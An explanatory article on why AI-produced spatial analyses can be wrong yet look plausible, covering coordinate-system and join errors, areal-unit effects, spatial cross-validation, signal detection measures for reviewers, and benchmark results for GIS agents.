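# Training professionals to challenge automated analyses: why plausible AI outputs need domain checks, and what teaching achieves

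## What it means to check an automated analysis

An automated analysis is a result that software produces wholly or mostly by itself, such as a map, table, diagnosis or written report. AI systems now produce all of these on request, and professionals in planning, medicine, engineering and research have to decide which ones to accept. The usual safeguard is to have a person review the result before anyone acts on it, but the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that putting a human into an automated decision process does not in itself improve the outcomes. Much depends on what the reviewer can notice and whether training can help them notice more.

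An analyst in a city planning office might ask an AI system what share of each district lies within 400 metres of a park. The system is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to produce text and code. Here it works as an agent, meaning it also runs tools in several steps. It finds a file of parks and a file of districts, writes a short program and runs it. A few minutes later she has a shaded map with a tidy legend and a table listing the share for every district, from 31 to 88 per cent.

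The first things she sees would probably not reveal an error. If the agent had used a ten-year-old park file, the map would have the same legend, the table would be just as tidy, and the shares would still fall between 0 and 100.

To look further, she needs to know a little about geographic information systems (GIS), the software for storing, analysing and mapping data tied to places. A GIS keeps a map as a stack of layers, one for each theme. A vector layer stores points, lines and polygons as lists of coordinates, and parks and districts normally come in this form. A raster layer divides the area into a grid of cells and stores a value for each cell, which suits elevation or satellite images. Every layer needs a coordinate reference system (CRS), the rule that links its coordinates to positions on the Earth and sets their unit. Some of these systems use degrees of latitude and longitude,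 while others flatten the Earth's curved surface onto a plane and use metres or feet.

For the park question, the program draws a zone of fixed width (a buffer) around every park, merges the buffers, cuts them along the district boundaries and divides the covered area in each district by the district's area. In many common tools, the "400" in that program takes the unit of the layer's coordinate reference system (CRS), so if the CRS uses degrees, the buffer width is 400 degrees instead of 400 metres.

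*Domain checks* are tests of a result that need knowledge of the subject. The analyst might measure on screen from the edge of a park to the edge of its buffer to see whether the distance is 400 metres, or look for a park that she knows opened last year. She might also question the result for a district on the city limits whose residents use a park just outside them, because the city's own file would leave that park out. Counting the rows of the table and confirming that no share exceeds 100 per cent are not domain checks, because they require no such knowledge.

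A *plausible error* is a wrong result that passes a reader's quick checks because it is complete, well formatted and within the expected range. That range depends on the reader. Anyone who has walked through a district of docks and warehouses would question a figure of 88 per cent for it, but a consultant in another country would not notice anything wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) point out in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that users often have no way to verify an output independently, and so depend on the system for what they know. Unlike the analyst, the councillor who reads her report cannot open the files.

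### How people fail at it

Psychologists who study pilots, clinicians and plant operators use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept automated advice instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the analyst pastes an incorrect figure of 62 per cent into a council paper. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when three new parks are absent from the file and the analyst, seeing no warning, does not check.

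*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than the task requires. For example, after twenty good maps, an analyst stops opening the layers. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate topics. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that complacency sets in when other work competes for the operator's attention.

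A course can teach people who have never heard of a CRS to check it, but it is much less clear that a course can stop people who already know the check from skipping it when they are busy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists training alongside design and organisational processes as ways to reduce the bias, and some of the problem may well require changes to design or processes instead.

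The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting automated advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure the idea, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". They also distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. An analyst with a deadline may distrust the agent but still use its map, so a course that makes people trust AI less does not necessarily improve their reliance on it.

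### Four approaches to teaching it

*Inspection* means checking the result, and the data and code behind it, against what one knows of the subject. Examples include measuring the buffer with a ruler and working out one district by hand.

*Provenance checking* means examining the record of where data, claims and results came from and how they were processed afterwards. The analyst would ask who published the park file and when, and whether the agent dropped any records.

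In the *investigation of failure cases*, learners study outputs that the teacher knows to be wrong and try to work out what happened and how they could have spotted the error. The outputs may come from real failures or contain *seeded errors*, which someone has inserted on purpose to teach or test checking.

*Uncertainty communication* means reporting how reliable a result is and where it is weak, and teaching people to focus their checking on the weak parts. A more specific form is what Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a "defeater", which is information that a system is unreliable in a particular case. A note that the park file has no entries for two districts would be a defeater for those two rows of the table.

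In practice the approaches overlap, since it is hard to investigate a failure without inspecting something. A simpler alternative is to give a general lesson on how AI works, or just to warn people that it makes mistakes. A warning alone doesn't indicate which outputs are wrong, so it would probably make people more suspicious of all of them. A good test therefore has to distinguish general suspicion from an improved ability to find errors.

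### Measuring whether someone catches errors

A reviewer receives a batch of outputs, some wrong and some correct, and flags the ones she would send back. Her *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs she flags. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates sensitivity (how well someone can detect errors) from response bias (how ready they are to report an error, given the evidence they perceive). Sensitivity is also called *discrimination*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed the theory as a framework for how people catch AI systems' errors.

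The model behind it is simple. Every output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs leave more on average, but the amount varies: some right maps look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for right outputs, and a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, for wrong ones. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds her threshold. The index d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the middles of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it comes straight from the two rates:

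d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. To see the reason for the subtraction, suppose she flags 10 per cent of the right outputs and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 90 per cent of the curve for right outputs lies below her threshold, which puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of that curve. For wrong outputs, 60 per cent of the curve lies below the same threshold, which puts it 0.25 standard deviations above the middle. The distance between the two middles, d', is therefore 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.

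The threshold also has an index, the criterion c, which equals −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means she wants strong evidence before she flags anything, and a negative c means she flags readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses both indices to study decisions made with AI help. In that study, a hit meant spotting a theme in a set of words, not an error by the AI. Comparing studies therefore requires checking what each one counts as a hit.

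In a constructed example, a reviewer takes a test of 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are right. She takes it once before any training. In one version she then takes course A, and in the other she takes course B.

| | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
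| After course A | 14 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| After course B | 14 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

After either course, she catches 14 errors instead of 8, so a test containing only wrong outputs would score the courses as equally good. But after course A she also flags 28 sound outputs, up from 8, and her d' is slightly lower. She catches more errors only because she has become more suspicious. After course B she also catches 14 errors, but with no extra false alarms, because she can now see a difference between wrong and sound outputs that she could not see before.

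Leaving out correct outputs is an easy mistake. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) gives the example of a memory test that shows people only faces they have already seen. Someone with no memory could score 100 per cent by answering "yes" each time. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake remains surprisingly common in published research.

Percent correct does not solve the problem. The reviewer makes 80 correct decisions out of 100 before training, 66 after course A and 86 after course B, which ranks the courses correctly. But a colleague who flags nothing also scores 80, because 80 of the outputs are right. *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of university teaching notes by Georgeson, gives an invented example. Doctors spot 80 per cent of tumours on X-rays and wrongly report one on 20 per cent of clear plates, while a machine spots 98 per cent and wrongly reports one on 38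 per cent. With equal numbers of each kind of plate, both are 80 per cent correct, but d' is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine is better at telling the plates apart and has a lower threshold for reporting a tumour.

Course A may still be worthwhile. It leads her to catch six more errors but raise 20 more false alarms, which is a good trade if a false alarm takes ten minutes to recheck and a missed error puts a flood wall in the wrong place. But her manager could probably have achieved the same result without the course, by telling her to send back anything that looks at all doubtful. A course has to achieve something that an instruction cannot, and a higher d' would be evidence that it does.

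The index d' assumes two bell curves of equal width, an assumption that real data often violate. Many medical studies therefore report the area under the ROC curve, which requires fewer assumptions. The curve plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. The formula for d' also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily in a class exercise with five seeded errors. The standard correction counts a perfect 20 out of 20 as 19.5.

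By the usual approximation, each d' in the table has a standard error of about a third. The drop after course A is therefore no evidence of a change in discrimination, and even the gain after course B would need more reviewers to be credible. A reviewer may also flag a map because they sense it is wrong, without being able to say why or repair it.

### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark runs an AI system on tasks with known answers and counts the failures. This gives an error rate for that system on those tasks at the time of testing. Because no people take part, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a person would have noticed the failures.

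The strongest design for measuring the effect of teaching randomly assigns people to take a course or not, then tests everyone on a mixture of right and wrong outputs. Comparing the same people before and after a course is weaker, since practice on the test can raise scores even if the teaching didn't help. A poor choice of measure can spoil even a good design. Raees and Papangelis discuss several common measures. Accuracy records only whether the final decision was correct. The agreement fraction is how often people side with the AI, and the switch fraction is how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. None of these measures shows whether people accepted the right advice and rejected the wrong advice.

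Of the 22 experiments in that review, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they differ greatly from the work of a planner with ten years of local knowledge and a real deadline.

Studies in medicine and process control come closer to that planner's situation, because the participants are trained staff working on realistic cases or simulators. Their findings about attention and habit plausibly hold for people who make maps. It is riskier to assume that a particular drill will work for mapmakers too, because chest X-rays and park maps are prone to different errors, and a specialist's check for one is no use on the other.

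Reports from courses address the subject most directly, but they usually provide the weakest evidence of what teaching achieves. They describe what a teacher tried and what students said about it afterwards. Students may well say they feel more confident, but Raees and Papangelis warn that such self-reported ratings do not necessarily reveal how people rely on AI. Accounts of single incidents show that a given error can get past competent people, but not how often it does.

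For any of these designs, the timing and content of the test matter. A reviewer who learned about degrees and metres in the morning will probably catch a buffer measured in degrees that afternoon, but catching a missing park file three months later is a much harder test of the same course.

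## Why wrong spatial results can look right

A spatial analysis can go wrong in its units, in how it matches records to places, in the areas it reports on, in the test of its accuracy, or in how far it extrapolates from its data. In each case the finished map looks much like a correct one, and each error needs a different check.

### Units and coordinate systems

Buffers of 400 degrees instead of 400 metres would cover the whole map and give every district a share of 100 per cent, which the analyst would notice at once. Converting the distance to degrees looks like a sensible repair but causes a more troublesome mistake. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres long, so 400 metres is about 0.0036 degrees, and a program that uses this figure draws buffers of roughly the right size.

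Buffers drawn in degrees are the right size only from north to south. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a degree of longitude gets shorter in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. At 52 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Rotterdam, the cosine is 0.616. A buffer of 0.0036 degrees around a single point reaches 400 metres north and south but only 400 × 0.616 = 246 metres east and west. Its area is π × 0.400 × 0.246 = 0.31 square kilometres. A true 400-metre circle covers 0.50 square kilometres, so the buffer is about 38 per cent too small.

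Switching to a CRS in metres doesn't necessarily help. Web Mercator, the projection behind most online maps, is nominally in metres, but it stretches distances by a factor of one over the cosine of the latitude, which is 1.62 at 52 degrees. At that latitude, a buffer of 400 Web Mercator metres reaches only about 246 real metres in every direction, so it covers about 38 per cent of the area it should (0.616 × 0.616).

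| Buffer around a point at 52° N | Reach north–south | Reach east–west | Area | Shape on an unprojected map | Shape on a Web Mercator map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on the Earth's surface | 400 m | 400 m | 0.50 km² | wide ellipse | circle |
| 0.0036 degrees | 400 m | 246 m | 0.31 km² | circle | tall ellipse |
| 400 Web Mercator metres | 246 m | 246 m | 0.19 km² | wide ellipse | circle |

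An unprojected map draws a degree of longitude as long as a degree of latitude, so the faulty buffer in degrees looks like a perfect circle and the correct one looks squashed. On a Web Mercator map, the correct buffer and the undersized one are both circles. The park itself counts towards the covered area, which slightly reduces the error for real parks. For a square park 200 metres on a side, the total covered area is about 30 per cent too small with the buffer in degrees and about half the true figure with the Web Mercator buffer. Every district's share drops but remains believable.

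The software sometimes prints a warning. In an example from R4DS's course notes *Geometry operations on projected/unprojected data*, a package for the programming language R warns that it assumes the distance "to be in decimal degrees", but still returns a buffer. An analyst who receives only the agent's map will never see that warning. Reading the code may not show which unit was used either, because the same command takes metres when the package's spherical geometry library is switched on.

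Newspapers and magazines have published maps with the projection error. Flater, an engineer at the GIS software company Esri, describes a newsmagazine map that showed 10,000- and 15,000-kilometre missile ranges around North Korea as circles on a flat map. Most of the world seemed to be out of reach. The corrected map, published two weeks later, put all of Europe and most of North America within 10,000 kilometres and left only South America beyond 15,000. The magazine was probably *The Economist*, which admitted in a 2003 correction that its circles on a Mercator projection had "greatly underestimated the potential reach of North Korea's missiles". A reader quoted that correction in a letter to the Santa Barbara Independent after the newspaper printed a similar map. *Mapping Armageddon Again?* (2017), a blog post from August of that year, describes the same error on a Web Mercator map.

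Flater points out that anyone who knew the size of the Earth could have caught the original error. A range of 15,000 kilometres makes a circle 30,000 kilometres across, which is three-quarters of the Earth's 40,000-kilometre circumference, but the circle on the map covered far less than that.

A faulty park buffer shows no such striking sign of error, so the analyst has to measure it, and the obvious method can repeat the mistake. Esri's software documentation page *Geodesic versus planar distance* distinguishes planar distance, a straight line on the flat map, from geodesic distance, which follows the curved surface of the Earth. On the faulty Web Mercator map, a planar measurement will give 400 metres, while a geodesic one will give 246. If the buffer was drawn in degrees, she has to measure it to the east or west, because the distance to the north will be correct.

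The shares don't show the Web Mercator error, because the projection inflates the district's area and the buffer's area by the same factor of about 2.6, which cancels in the division. But if she asks for the district areas in square kilometres and compares one with the figure on the city's website, the discrepancy is easy to see. Converting both layers to a projected CRS suited to the city before buffering fixes the error. *Reprojecting geographic data*, a chapter of an online textbook, does this for London with a buffer of 111,320 metres and gets a border that is the same distance from the city in every direction.

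### Joins and boundaries

The analyst now asks how many people live in each district, and the agent joins a population table to the map of 40 districts by name. One district is written "Saint Mary's" on the map but "St Mary's" in the table, and the table lists another district twice because the statistics office kept both an old and a revised figure. The agent uses a common type of join that keeps only matching rows, so Saint Mary's drops out, the other district appears twice, and the result still has 40 rows.

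On screen, the doubled district is two identical polygons, one on top of the other, so it looks like any other district. Saint Mary's is a gap, which resembles a district in the lowest class if the background is pale grey. Suppose the city has 612,000 residents, with 9,000 in Saint Mary's and 21,000 in the doubled district. If the old and revised figures are about the same, the table adds up to 624,000, and someone who compares this with the official total may attribute the 2 per cent difference to a different census year. A better check is to list the names that failed to match and the names that occur more than once, because this finds the two errors separately, before they can offset each other.

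Duplication gets worse when one record correctly matches many. If the agent joins districts to parks, a district of 18,000 people with five parks becomes five rows, and adding up the population column without removing the repeats gives 90,000 residents.

Joining parks to districts by location instead of by name requires a rule for when a park counts as being in a district, and GIS software offers several. The rule usually called "intersects" matches a park to a district if the two shapes share any point, even one on the boundary. "Within" matches them only if the park lies wholly inside the district.

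Suppose two neighbouring districts have 12 parks between them. Five lie well inside the northern district, four lie well inside the southern one, and two straddle the border. The last is entirely in the southern district, but its edge runs along the border. With "intersects", the north gets 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 parks and the south gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, for a total of 15. With "within", each district gets 5, for a total of 10. Neither total is 12, but someone looking at the map of one district is unlikely to add up both counts. An analyst can expose the problem by comparing the sum of the district counts with the number of parks in the file. She can then find out which rule the agent used by clicking on a park that she knows is on the border.

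The agent's rule might still be the right one. Someone who lives beside the border can walk into a park that merely touches it, so "intersects" suits a question about access, but not one about which district's budget pays for mowing. If the park file and the district file come from different surveys, small drawing errors will also make their border lines differ by a metre or two, and "intersects" will then assign a park to a district that it does not touch.

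### The choice of areas

A result can also mislead even when every distance and join is correct. Statistics for areas depend on where the boundaries are drawn and how large the areas are, which is known as the *modifiable areal unit problem*. In *Artificial Intelligence in Geographical Research*, an overview of twelve studies that apply AI to geography, Magyari-Sáska (2026) notes that the spatial unit in a model influences both the pattern researchers detect and the conclusion they reach.

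In a hypothetical example, four city blocks form a square, and each has 1,000 residents. The council wants to know whether poorer areas have worse access to parks.

| Area | Residents | On low incomes | Within 400 m of a park |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west block | 1,000 | 70% | 50% |
| North-east block | 1,000 | 50% | 30% |
| South-west block | 1,000 | 40% | 80% |
| South-east block | 1,000 | 20% | 40% |
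| **First grouping:** North | 2,000 | 60% | 40% |
| South | 2,000 | 30% | 60% |
| **Second grouping:** West | 2,000 | 55% | 65% |
| East | 2,000 | 35% | 35% |

If the council divides the square into northern and southern districts, the poorer district has less access to parks, 40 per cent against 60. If it divides the square into western and eastern districts, the poorer district has more access, 65 per cent against 35. The people, parks and incomes are the same in both cases. Each map shows a clear difference between two shaded districts, and the arithmetic behind both is correct. The mistake is to treat a result that depends on the boundaries as a fact about the city. To find it, the analyst has to repeat the calculation with the smallest areas available and with at least one other grouping.

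Using smaller areas doesn't prevent a related mistake, the *ecological fallacy*, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. A councillor who compares the northern and southern districts may well conclude that people on low incomes are less likely to live near a park. In the four blocks together, 1,800 people have low incomes and 2,000 live near a park. Suppose that the 800 people near a park in the two northern blocks all have low incomes, and that in the two southern blocks all 600 people on low incomes live near a park, as do 600 better-off neighbours. Every percentage in the table still holds, but 1,400 of the 1,800 people on low incomes (78 per cent) live near a park, compared with 600 of the other 2,200 (27 per cent).

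The table doesn't record who lives near the parks, so it can't show whether this or the opposite happened. Only data on households or individuals could. An agent that writes "low-income residents have poorer access to parks" under a district map is claiming more than its data support. A reviewer can check for this error by asking whether the sentence is about places or people.

### Testing a model on its neighbours

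Many maps are predictions. Asked for a map of summer night temperatures, an agent might take readings from 60 sensors, train a model to relate them to tree cover, building height and so on, and then predict a temperature for every square of the city. It would probably also report an accuracy score, which usually comes from *cross-validation*, a way of testing a model on data left out of its training. The ordinary version works like this:

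1. Divide the 60 sensors at random into ten groups, or folds, of six.
2. Leave one fold out and train the model on the other 54 sensors.
3. Predict the temperature at the six left-out sensors and compare the predictions with their readings.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then combine the errors into one score.

Suppose the sensors stand in five clusters of twelve, each in a different neighbourhood. Almost every left-out sensor then has about ten others close by in the training data. Nearby places tend to have similar values, which is called *spatial autocorrelation*. The model can therefore score well by giving each left-out sensor roughly the same temperature as its neighbours, whether or not tree cover and building height help it predict temperature. Most of the city has no sensor nearby, so a good score in this test is a poor guide to the model's accuracy there.

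*Spatial cross-validation* starts instead by dividing the sensors by location, so each fold is a whole neighbourhood and the model has to predict for a part of the city that its training data didn't cover.

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon showed strikingly opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though the models behind both had good accuracy scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues investigated how this could happen in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). They repeated the usual procedure with better data, using forest inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees, to estimate aboveground biomass (the mass of the trees above the soil) for one-kilometre squares. After removing squares with too few plots, recent forest loss and other problems, they had 28,225.

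Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nine of its 36 predictors came from a satellite sensor, and the other 27 described climate, terrain and soil. They scored the model by R² and by the typical size of its error in tonnes per hectare. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, which runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation).

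| Test | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 t/ha (19%) |
| Spatial cross-validation, 44 folds | 0.14 | 77.5 t/ha (26%) |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82 t/ha (27.7%) |

The model accounts for more than half the variation in biomass in the random test, but does only slightly better in the spatial test than guessing the average for every square. Ploton and colleagues chose folds up to 150 kilometres across because biomass in their data was similar over distances of up to about 120 kilometres.

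They also tested the model on one square at a time, after removing all the training squares within a given radius. With nothing removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away and to almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A second random forest, given only the coordinates of each square, did about as well at every radius. The 36 predictors seem to have served mainly to indicate location. From them alone, a model could locate a square to within about 25 kilometres and then predict its biomass from that of neighbouring squares.

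Under random cross-validation, Ploton and colleagues found no clustering of the model's errors on the map. Such clustering is a standard warning sign, so an analyst who checked for it would have accepted a bad model. They suspected that other maps had the same weakness. For a published global map of soil nematodes, a kind of worm, the original researchers had reported an R² of 0.86 with 73 predictors. Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 using only the coordinates.

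The problem also occurs outside forest studies. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), a study of how many households in each census tract fail to return their forms, one model had a typical error of 3.9 percentage points with random folds and 5.0 when each fold was a whole region. A second model was slightly better than the first in the random test and slightly worse in the regional one, so the choice of test also changed which model ranked higher. The title of another study, *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), reports a similar effect on a comparison of AI methods. Embeddings are numerical summaries of satellite images that an AI model has learned to produce. That study already used spatial folds, and its researchers added a buffer to test whether forest parcels near the edges of the folds still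 affected the scores.

It would be easy to conclude that spatial cross-validation gives the true accuracy of a map. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argued that it does not. A map covers places close to the training data as well as places far away, and spatial cross-validation tests only the distant ones. It may also remove whole types of environment from the training data, so that the model fails in the test on conditions it would have handled in practice. (Ploton and colleagues had foreseen part of this and built a safeguard against it into their one-square-at-a-time test.)

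To measure the effect, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, as the truth, so they knew the right answer everywhere. They drew 500 evenly spaced samples, 500 random ones and 500 clustered ones, each containing 500 map squares. For each sample, they trained a random forest and compared the error estimated by cross-validation with the real error over the whole region. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the evenly spaced and random samples but too optimistic for the clustered ones. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic, and the version that removes training data within a circle around each test point severely overestimated the error under all three designs.

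They recommend *probability sampling* instead. Someone picks new test sites by a random procedure that gives every place on the map a chance of selection, with the chance known for each place picked, and a field team measures what is there. The average error at these sites is an unbiased estimate of the error of the whole map, whether or not neighbouring places resemble each other, because chance alone decided how close each test site is to the training data. The drawback is the cost of fieldwork.

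Although their titles suggest disagreement, both papers find that random cross-validation overstates a map's accuracy when the training data are clustered, as the central African inventories are, with large gaps between dense clusters. The R² of 0.53 is therefore almost certainly too high for the region as a whole. The 0.14 may be too low, and only new plots at randomly chosen sites would establish the correct figure. The comparison between the model with 36 predictors and the one with only coordinates is harder to dismiss, because both were evaluated with the same tests.

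More recent work has moved towards testing models at the distances over which they must predict. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation with additional sampling designs. They measured the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training point, then chose folds so that the left-out points were about as far from the remaining data as the mapped places were from the training points. This method is close to random cross-validation when the training data are evenly scattered and closer to spatial cross-validation when they are clustered. The method gave reliable estimates in every design except the one where the model had to predict for a separate region.

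An analyst who receives a temperature map with an R² of 0.8 can check whether that score applies to the whole map without running anything. She can ask how far a typical place on the map is from the nearest sensor, and how far the test sensors were from the training sensors. If the first distance is three kilometres and the second is 200 metres, the score was measured on easier predictions than those for a typical place on the map.

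### Predictions where there are no data

In that separate region, every form of cross-validation that Linnenbrink and colleagues tried overestimated accuracy. Errors at left-out points indicate the errors across the rest of the map only if those points resemble it. Suppose all 60 sensors are in the built-up centre, while the map extends to wooded hills on the edge of the city. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so the temperatures it predicts for the hills fall within the range of those in the centre. The map then shows a smooth transition from the streets to the woods, with no mark where the sensor coverage ends.

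A model's own uncertainty estimate may not show where its predictions stop being reliable. A common method measures how much the individual trees of a random forest disagree. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) showed an example in which the resulting intervals stayed equally wide beyond the range of the data, although the predictions there were highly unreliable. They proposed a way to identify the *area of applicability*, which they define as the area where the cross-validation error holds on average.

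The method asks how different each place is from the training data in its predictors, such as tree cover or elevation, and ignores how far away it is on the ground. It first puts all the predictors on a common scale and multiplies each one by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an irrelevant predictor counts for little. For each place k on the map it then finds the most similar training point and calculates a dissimilarity index:

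DI = dₖ / d̄

Here dₖ is the distance to that nearest training point, measured in the weighted predictors, and d̄ is the average distance between training points. A place identical to a training point has an index of 0. In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, dₖ is 2.46 and d̄ is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The place therefore differs more from its nearest training point than training points differ from each other on average.

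Finally, the method sets a limit by calculating the index for each training point too, using the nearest training point in a different fold. These values measure how unfamiliar the test points were during cross-validation. Places with an index above the 95th percentile of these values fall outside the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma chose this percentile after trying several limits on 972 simulated mapping tasks.

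In one of those tasks, a good overall score hid large errors in parts of the map. A random forest was trained on 50 randomly placed points to predict a simulated quantity that varied between 0 and 1 across Europe. Cross-validation gave an R² of 0.95 and a typical error of 0.08. The real error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability but 0.38 outside it, where the predictions were almost unrelated to the true values (correlation 0.16). Because most of the map lay inside the area, the error for the whole of Europe was still only 0.10. Parts of the Alps and the west coast of Norway stood out as unlike the training data. The dissimilarity index tracked the real errors fairly well (correlation 0.71), whereas the disagreement between the forest's trees showed quite different patterns.

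The same paper also compared random and spatial cross-validation using clustered training points. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, and spatial cross-validation gave 0.039. Each estimate was about right within its own area of applicability, where the real errors were 0.024 and 0.043, but the area for random cross-validation was much smaller. Its lower estimate was accurate for places very close to the training data, but applying it to the entire map would have been a mistake.

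There are good reasons to treat the boundary as approximate. In the simulations, the predictors fully determined the quantity on the map, so unfamiliar conditions were the main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track errors less closely in real tasks, where the predictors often explain only part of the variation. A prediction for an unfamiliar place may also be correct, because a high index means only that the model is untested in such conditions. The boundary also depends on the software. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes an R package for assessing spatial models, the method's 2021 journal version sets the boundary at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range instead of at the 95th percentile. Meyer and Pebesma also worried that one isolated training point could make a whole type of environment seem familiar. The software described in *The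 CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) now also calculates the density of training points around each place.

The analyst can do the simplest version of this check without any of this software, by plotting the sensors on the temperature map and looking for kinds of terrain that have no sensors.

### Why the usual signs of success miss these errors

An agent that finishes a job like these typically offers three signs that it went well: the program ran without an error, the map displayed properly, and the score was high. A program runs if its instructions can be carried out, and a computer can draw a buffer of 0.0036 degrees or join tables that spell the same name differently. A map displays properly if its shapes are valid and its values fit the legend. Both can happen even if 400 units on the map are not 400 metres on the ground, or if the districts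 do not suit the question.

Scores come closer to a real test, but a global score averages over the whole map. Magyari-Sáska warns that a single accuracy value may hide poor performance in particular regions, seasons or types of terrain. Lyu (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Matrices*, reached a similar conclusion from two deep-learning tasks, detecting buildings and merging satellite images. In these tasks, standard error measures could mislead when used alone because they captured spatial aspects poorly.

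Several of the checks that miss these errors also share an assumption with the result. The planar ruler uses the same distorted projection as the buffer, the randomly chosen test sensors stand in the same streets as the training sensors, and the row count comes from the table that the join has already damaged. An effective check needs information from outside the analysis, such as the official area of a district, the analyst's first-hand knowledge of a park, or readings from a part of the city that the model never used.

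## How often AI systems get spatial analysis wrong

An AI agent can fail at a GIS task visibly, by stopping with an error message or returning no file, or it can finish normally and return a wrong map. In recent tests of the stronger models, wrong maps were far more common than visible failures. Overall failure rates range from zero to almost 90 per cent, partly because researchers measure success so differently.

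### Tasks with a known answer

Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the 349 tasks in *GISAgentBench* from questions that working analysts had posted on the forum GIS Stack Exchange. They started with about 110,000 threads and dropped those about installing software or styling maps and those that a single operation could solve. The forum's answers may have been in models' training data, so the researchers moved each problem to new data from one of six areas, such as New York City or the western Netherlands. One task, which closely resembles the park question, is to draw a 400-metre buffer around every New York census tract and calculate what percentage of it is parkland.

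Every agent had the same 128 GIS operations and could make up to 50 calls. The reference solutions need about 12 calls on average, and each call works on the file produced by the previous one. A run passes only if its output file has the required columns, geometry type and CRS, and every value is within 0.01 per cent of the reference. If the correct figure for a tract is 62 per cent, an answer of 62.005 passes and 62.01 fails.

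| Model | Tasks solved | Closeness (0 to 1) | Calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.7% | 0.66 | 2.9% |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 29.5% | 0.61 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 0.60 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.54 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.44 | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.38 | 9.5% |

Long chains of steps help explain the low success rates. If each of 12 steps succeeds 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only about a third of the time. Models do better on single steps. *GeoJSEval* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 earlier models on writing individual mapping functions, and the best one got 76 per cent right at the first attempt.

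The closeness score gives partial credit for correct numbers, categories and shapes, and a missing file scores 0. It is two to three times as high as the success rate for every model, so a typical failed run still got much of the answer right. But many plausible errors are also close to the right answer. In the rows that Pothuri and colleagues could match to the reference, the numbers were off by 10 to 14 per cent on average, depending on the model, and 11 to 17 per cent of the reference rows had no match. A polygon counts as a match if its overlap with the reference is at least half of the area the two cover together. The park buffer drawn in degrees would therefore count, because it covers 62 per cent of the correct buffer and nothing outside it.

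### What counts as wrong

Some strict failures would not bother a client. In one task, the agent had to place a point inside each neighbourhood of the San Francisco Bay Area and record its coordinates in metres. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the points before converting the map to metres, while the reference solution converted the map first, so their points differ. Both sets lie inside the right neighbourhoods and would work for placing labels, but the run scored zero even for closeness.

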